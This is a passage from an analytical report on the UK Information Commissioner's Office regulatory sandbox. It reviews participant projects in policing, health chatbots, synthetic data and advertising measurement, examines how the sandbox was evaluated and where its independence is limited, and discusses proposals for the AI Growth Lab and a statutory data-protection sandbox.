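The ICO encouraged West Yorkshire Police to publish its fairness findings and cited Avon and Somerset Police's data science web page as an example of openness. Avon and Somerset says on its website that a dedicated ethics group reviews every project. But a spokesperson told Wilding and Burgess, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, that the group had never met because no model had raised potential ethical issues. An independent auditor found that most of the 13 Avon and Somerset models it reviewed had low precision, meaning that many of the people they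 flagged were false alarms. For outsiders to judge whether its model works, West Yorkshire would need to publish its error rates as well as describe its safeguards.

### Advice and conversation tools

Jisc, a not-for-profit body that supports universities and colleges, also wanted to help people before a crisis. In the sandbox, it wrote a code of practice for universities that analyse student activity to improve wellbeing support, rather than building a prediction model. The ICO helped it separate research on the data from acting on the results, so that a university assesses the risks and legal requirements of each. For example, a university might first study whether students who stop visiting the library are more likely to need counselling. Contacting a student because their visits have stopped is a separate use of the data, and a mistake could distress them.

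Universities may also struggle to find a lawful basis. They count as public authorities, but do not always have a clear enough legal footing to rely on public task. Jisc's code includes tools for writing a DPIA and for checking whether a new use of data is compatible with the original one (Cormack, 2020, *Wellbeing Analytics Code of Practice*).

The head of data privacy at the drug company Novartis said in Hulme's *Combining privacy and innovation* (2020) that the company wanted to know how to explain its voice technology clearly to patients and how to ensure that the voice data was accurate. In a clinic, a misheard symptom could end up in a patient's record.

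The ICO reported in 2021 that Novartis had decided during the pandemic to develop the product without voice so that it could help the NHS sooner. Patients would instead enter information online, and clinicians would use it to spot changes and decide whom to see first. The ICO still advised on voice and automated decisions, but the project did not show how well the voice technology would have worked with patients.

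Good With, a start-up, was developing apps to teach young adults about money. The apps would include a virtual assistant that combined several sources of personal data into a "financial readiness score", according to IAPP's *ICO publishes final report on startup's participation in its Regulatory Sandbox* (2023). The company agreed to map its data, write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and work on a privacy dashboard for users. Users might volunteer sensitive information, for example by mentioning depression or a pregnancy when explaining a missed payment, so the map would need to cover what happens to such remarks, including whether they could affect the score.

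The Cancer Awareness Trust faced the same problem with more serious illnesses. Its planned website would answer questions about cancer using a commercial generative AI model. The system would retrieve documents relevant to each question from a library checked by cancer specialists, and the model would base its answer on them. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented answers less likely but does not rule them out.

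People could use the basic service without an account, but might still type in a relative's name and diagnosis. The ICO thought consent would be impractical there, partly because users might be asking on someone else's behalf. Legitimate interests could be a better lawful basis if the trust limited its use of the data, for example by not storing the questions. For the health information, the ICO discussed a special category condition for organisations that support people with a particular medical condition.

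The main safeguards were filters to remove unnecessary personal details from questions, answers and system logs. The trust also planned to make clear that the service did not give medical advice. The trust tested design ideas with users but went into liquidation before the ICO published the exit report in March 2026. The ICO therefore focused on lessons for other organisations.

### Sharing less personal data

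The trust had also hoped to share anonymous findings with charities and researchers. The ICO warned that internet addresses, locations and the wording of questions could still identify people, and that full anonymity is hard to guarantee. It recommended testing whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone by combining the anonymised data with other available information.

FutureFlow looks for financial crime in pseudonymised transactions, in which codes replace the details that identify customers. If an account keeps the same code, an analyst can follow money from one bank to another without knowing whose it is. A bank that holds the key can look up a suspicious account. The data is therefore still personal, and so is an alert that leads back to a customer. The ICO's opinion that FutureFlow was probably processing the data lawfully also implies that the data is personal, since data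 protection law applies only to personal data.

Smart Data Foundry, which left the sandbox in 2023, worked on synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. A software company could use such records to test a budgeting app without seeing anyone's bank account. Whether synthetic data is personal depends on how the organisation made it and whether it can reveal anything about a real person. If a town has one resident with an income of £3 million and the artificial data reproduces that person's spending, an intruder might recognise them. Records based only on general statistics carry much less risk.

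Meta, which left the Sandbox in September 2025, wanted to measure the effectiveness of online adverts without tracking individuals through cookies. This requires combining the platform's records of who saw an advert with the advertiser's records of who bought the product. Secure computation can produce totals from both sets of records without either company seeing the other's. One common method splits each record into random-looking parts and sends them to different servers. A purchase, recorded as 1, might become 58 on one server and −57 on another. Each server adds up its own numbers, and only the sum of the servers' totals shows how many people bought the product.

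The records used in this calculation are still personal data, so both companies need a lawful basis to use them. The total can be anonymous if it covers enough people, but a total for an advert that only one person saw would reveal whether that person bought the product. In its summary of the project, the ICO describes the aim as "improving user privacy", which is a more modest goal than making all the data anonymous.

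The other five projects from the first phase were not mainly about AI. NHS Digital's consent system and the housing ministry's Blackpool project needed little or no AI. According to DataIQ, the ministry hoped to learn from its matched records how to improve rented homes. The Greater London Authority's project, SafeStats, was mainly about data sharing, and TrustElevate's age and consent checks had no clear role for AI. Tonic Analytics' project came closer to AI because it used data analytics.

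## Judging the results and the sandbox's influence

The ICO has evaluated the sandbox mainly by asking participants what they thought of it. Their answers are very favourable, but they are mostly about the service participants received rather than what the sandbox achieved.

| Phase and stage | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, overall | Number not given | 90% satisfaction |
| Second phase, while applying | The 14 participants | Average score of 9.1 out of 10 |
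| Second phase, while planning | 13 of the 14 | Average score of 9.7 out of 10 |
| Second phase, after finishing | 8 of the 14 | All said they better understood what the law required and felt more confident about complying |

The 90% figure is hard to interpret. In its 2021 review, the ICO says it asked participants to rate statements from 1 to 10, but doesn't explain how it turned the ratings into a percentage. With only ten participants, 90% could mean that nine were satisfied or that the average rating was 9. The ICO also says it collected quantitative feedback as participants left, but it published only general themes from it.

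Participants gave the two second-phase scores before the main work began, rating such things as how quickly staff answered questions and how well they understood the product. The survey after the projects ended is more useful. Nearly all of the eight respondents told the ICO that taking part had saved them significant sums, for example on lawyers and consultants. Two estimated their savings at £100,000 to £499,999 and two at £20,000 to £49,999, for a combined estimate of £240,000 to £1.1 million.

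These are estimates of what the companies would have spent without the sandbox, which nobody can observe. Some companies might have bought less advice or dropped the project. The ICO also did not subtract its own staff costs, so the figures do not show that the sandbox saves money overall. The six participants who did not complete the survey may have had a different experience, although some may have left the sandbox before the new survey existed. Organisations may also hesitate to criticise a regulator that can still fine them.

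A better test would compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The ICO could ask the organisations it rejected in the first phase whether they launched their products, how long that took and whether they later broke the law. The groups would be small and differ in other ways, but comparing them would be more informative than satisfaction scores.

The written comments were more useful in practice. Applicants complained that the first form did not say how much to write. Some asked the ICO to screen organisations before they spent time on a full application, and it now does. One participant wanted staff to identify the key policy questions earlier, and the ICO said it was working on this.

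The ICO's 2025/26 annual report credits the sandbox with helping organisations to "bring innovative products and services to market", but some products never reached the market. Heathrow did not run its planned passenger trial, and the Cancer Awareness Trust went into liquidation. The ICO's account of Thames Valley Police, which was combining data from several public bodies to prevent violence, gives firmer evidence of a benefit. Sandbox staff found extra risks from keeping data too long and from matching records to the wrong person, and they helped the force reduce how much personal data it planned to use.

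### Cost, speed and independence

The sandbox takes only about five organisations a year. Expanding it would be difficult because the ICO has struggled to recruit and keep people with the right skills, according to the UK government's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023). The ICO's main defence is that others can learn from the exit reports and from guidance the projects helped to improve. This is plausible, but the sandbox's value then depends heavily on how many people use those documents, which the ICO's surveys of participants do not measure.

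The sandbox is also slow. A company that spends more than a year in it may have to make its main design choices before the advice arrives, or delay its launch. The ICO appears to accept some of this criticism. In July 2026 it promised to make the existing sandbox "run faster, with clearer outputs and conclusions", according to UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox*.

The early projects give some support to the call for clearer conclusions. The housing ministry received a checklist of points to consider "in lieu of informal steers". Tonic Analytics got a more useful answer, as the ICO thought the company's technology was probably processing data securely and lawfully for research into law enforcement. This made the company's partners more confident. Such an opinion does not bind the ICO if the same issue comes up again, though the ICO would take it into account.

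This caution is reasonable because the product may change and a court may interpret the law differently. But the ICO could be more definite on narrow questions. For example, without approving the whole product, it could say that a company is a controller when it trains a model in a specified way.

The ICO is also both adviser and enforcer. Participants that reveal a weakness are telling the body that could later investigate them, and the terms allow the ICO to act on problems it discovers through the sandbox. A cautious company might therefore hold back the hardest questions, which are the ones the sandbox exists to answer. The ICO replies that the most candid participants seemed to learn the most, and that it offers some reassurance about accidental breaches. A separate advisory body would avoid the conflict, but its advice would be less useful because the ICO could disagree with it.

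The opposite danger is that staff become too sympathetic to companies they have worked with for months. The change to the biometric guidance that helped Yoti was defensible, and the ICO explained it in a public report, but rivals and privacy campaigners did not have the same access to make their case.

The last major criticism is that the sandbox cannot permit a test that the law forbids, a limit that more staff or faster advice would not remove. CIPL (2018) warned before the scheme opened that the law did not explicitly provide for a sandbox. Participants can run live trials that comply with the law, as West Yorkshire Police planned to do. But the ICO wrote in its January 2026 letter that some real-world testing of emerging technologies is not currently permissible under data protection rules.

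### How the lessons reach other organisations

The sandbox's clearest effect on guidance is the change that followed Yoti's project, because anyone can compare the old and new wording. For most other projects, the evidence is the ICO's own statement that they made a difference.

Onfido's work contributed to the ICO's guidance on AI by showing how hard it is to apply the law when one company trains a model and many others use it. In a 2020 progress report, Hulme also linked the sandbox's work on face recognition to the ICO's thinking about how organisations could lawfully use sensitive data to test for racial bias. NHS Digital's project contributed to guidance on special category data. FlyingBinary, which was developing an online service for people with conditions such as eating disorders, commented on an early design of the ICO's framework for judging children's best interests.

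The ICO makes weaker claims about some projects. In 2021 it said Heathrow's project "will impact" its guidance on explicit consent. Its later biometric guidance ruled out the airport's boarding pass idea, but the ICO could have reached that position without the project. In 2024 it expected its final guidance on anonymisation to include lessons from Zamna, which checks airline passengers' documents, and from Smart Data Foundry.

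Some of the sandbox's lessons have spread beyond the ICO. After working with Thames Valley Police, the ICO helped the Home Office update the data protection passages in its guidance on preventing serious violence, which applies to councils, health bodies and other police forces. Novartis planned to give the NHS a draft DPIA and privacy notice that each NHS organisation could adapt. The Gambling Commission's project on combining data about a gambler from different companies led to a second project, in which the industry's trade body worked on a trial with six operators.

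Sandbox staff also pass on what they learn to colleagues. For example, the ICO learned from Good With's chatbot about the sensitive information that users volunteer. This could help staff who audit AI systems, who would know to check whether a company deletes such information. But the ICO does not mention AI audits in either review's account of the sandbox's impact.

The ICO's plans for 2026/27 include an AI code of practice and guidance on AI agents, according to ICO correspondence with ministers. Both could sensibly use the sandbox's findings. If the code cited the projects behind its advice, outsiders could judge the sandbox's influence.

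### Sandboxes in other countries

In its 2021 review, the ICO claimed to have helped inspire the French and Norwegian data protection sandboxes, citing only a blog post by the law firm Hunton. The ICO has also said that its staff regularly meet foreign public bodies and other data protection authorities that are considering sandboxes. These meetings show that those bodies sought the ICO's advice, but not which features they copied.

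The Norwegian and French sandboxes resemble the ICO's. Norway's authority, Datatilsynet, began its first projects in 2021 and initially accepted only AI projects. France's CNIL chooses a theme for each round, such as health in 2021, education in 2022 and AI in public services in 2023. Both advise a small number of organisations and publish what they learn, and neither can exempt a participant from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The ICO cannot exempt participants from data protection law either, which may explain some of the resemblance.

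By contrast, Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, which it can run alone or with other states. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the Act's timetable and sandbox rules.

These sandboxes offer more legal protection than the ICO's:

- Authorities may not fine a participant for breaking the AI Act if it follows the sandbox plan and their guidance in good faith. This protection can extend to data protection law if the data protection authority took part and gave guidance.
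- Participants can use the exit report as evidence that their system complies with the Act.
- Under Article 59, a participant can reuse personal data collected for another purpose to develop certain AI systems in the public interest, subject to strict conditions.

Participants remain liable for any harm they cause. If a hospital's AI system misses a tumour during a test, the hospital might avoid a fine because it followed the authority's guidance, but the patient could still claim compensation. The ICO's regulatory comfort offers weaker protection, and the ICO cannot grant permission to reuse data.

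The ICO does not claim in either review to have influenced Article 57. The similarities are not good evidence of influence, because financial regulators in many countries were already running sandboxes when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021.

### From the Vallance review to the AI Growth Lab

Pressure for a broader AI sandbox grew after the 2023 review of technology regulation led by Patrick Vallance, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser. The review found that dealing with several regulators could be a heavy burden, especially for small companies that did not know which one to approach. It recommended that regulators open a joint AI sandbox within six months.

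The ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority set up something more modest, the AI and Digital Hub, which ran as a pilot from April 2024 to April 2025. A company could ask a question that involved at least two of the regulators and receive a joint, informal answer. For instance, a bank planning a chatbot could ask how the rules on financial advice and personal data fitted together. The regulators published case studies based on their answers. The hub did not supervise trials or suspend any rules.

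The government returned to the idea of a sandbox in October 2025 with its *AI Growth Lab call for evidence*. The lab would let companies test AI products in closely supervised pilots while the government modified some of the rules that block them. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it would cover the whole economy but start with priority sectors such as financial services and life sciences. The call for evidence named the ICO's sandbox as one of several precedents, as the published response from the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner shows, though the power to modify rules is closer to what the Financial Conduct Authority already does.

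Responsible AI UK, a research programme, thought that a lab covering several regulators could improve coordination and stop companies from seeking out the most lenient one. But it warned that involving more regulators could cause delays, and that a poorly designed scheme could cost more than it was worth. It also criticised the lack of a meaningful role for people whose protections the lab might relax.

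Eleonor Duhs, a lawyer who helped negotiate the GDPR for the UK, sees "switching off" legislation in a sandbox as part of a wider shift of power from Parliament to ministers. She also said that refusing to enforce the law there could run into constitutional problems, according to IAPP's *The potential and perils of the UK's AI growth labs proposal*. Since 1689 the government has needed Parliament's consent to suspend a law. A new act could give that consent, but if it let ministers choose later which rules to suspend, Parliament would be consenting without knowing which ones. Luke Scanlon of Pinsent Masons wanted more clarity about who is liable if a test goes wrong, which he thought would make businesses more willing to invest.

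Asked in the House of Lords whether safety obligations would be off limits, the minister Baroness Lloyd said the lab would have built-in safeguards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026). In May 2026 the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, included a Regulating for Growth Bill to create sandboxes across the economy. If a trial succeeded, the government could remove the rule permanently, according to Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech*.

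Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point* describes how the new Burnham government then abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had proposed the lab. But the broad aim survived, and in September 2026 the government promised powers to help businesses test technologies ranging from delivery robots to medical treatments (HM Treasury, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*).

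### The proposed statutory sandbox

The ICO had been developing a similar idea for data protection law. In March 2025 it announced plans for an "experimentation regime", starting with the consent rules for online advertising, according to IAPP's *New ICO regulatory commitments aim to support economic progress*. The Regulatory Innovation Office, a government unit that tries to speed up the regulation of new technologies, later paid for a feasibility study. The ICO commissioned a citizens' jury and research on the likely demand for the scheme and its likely economic impact. It also awarded a £70,635 contract for research on public attitudes to the scheme, according to Stotles' *Experimentation Public Sentiment Research*.

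The ICO published its reports at the end of July 2026 and concluded that a statutory sandbox was feasible but would need an act of Parliament. Such a sandbox could lift selected data protection rules for a limited time. According to MLex's *Sandbox to test AI uses is only feasible with new legislation* (2026), the ICO found existing sandboxes inadequate because they could do little for tests on live data that pushed the boundaries of the law, or for problems that involved several regulators.

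A company might want an exemption from the rule that organisations must collect only the data they need. The ICO told Thames Valley Police that controllers must not collect personal data on the off chance that it will be useful, but an AI developer may not know which data is useful until it has tried a wide range. For example, a hospital might suspect that a model could predict falls from prescriptions alone, and want to compare it with a model that used patients' full records. A temporary exemption could allow that comparison under supervision, and the result might show that the finished product needed less data. But the test would expose patients' full records and might find nothing.

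The ICO identified its own independence, people's rights and public trust as the main challenges. Its independence would be at risk if ministers could choose which companies got exemptions and expect the ICO to supervise them. To protect people's rights, the law would need to settle whether they could refuse to take part, who would compensate them for harm and what would happen to their data afterwards. An exemption could also cause trouble with the EU, which allows personal data to flow freely to the UK because it considers British data protection essentially equivalent to its own.

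The ICO estimated that only about 36 organisations would use the scheme through 2040, but still thought the benefits could be significant (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK data-law exemptions for AI could bring significant benefits, regulator says*). If the scheme opened in 2027, it would average fewer than three organisations a year, about half the present sandbox's rate so far.

With so few users, large benefits would have to come from a handful of very valuable products or from trials that led to better rules for everyone. The government's plan to remove rules permanently after successful trials fits the second route. But a few closely supervised volunteers are likely to behave better than ordinary companies would without the rule, so a trial without complaints would be weak evidence for abolishing it.

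The ICO has left the decision on legislation to the government. It said that in the meantime it would keep developing the existing sandbox and look for new projects in areas such as legal services.
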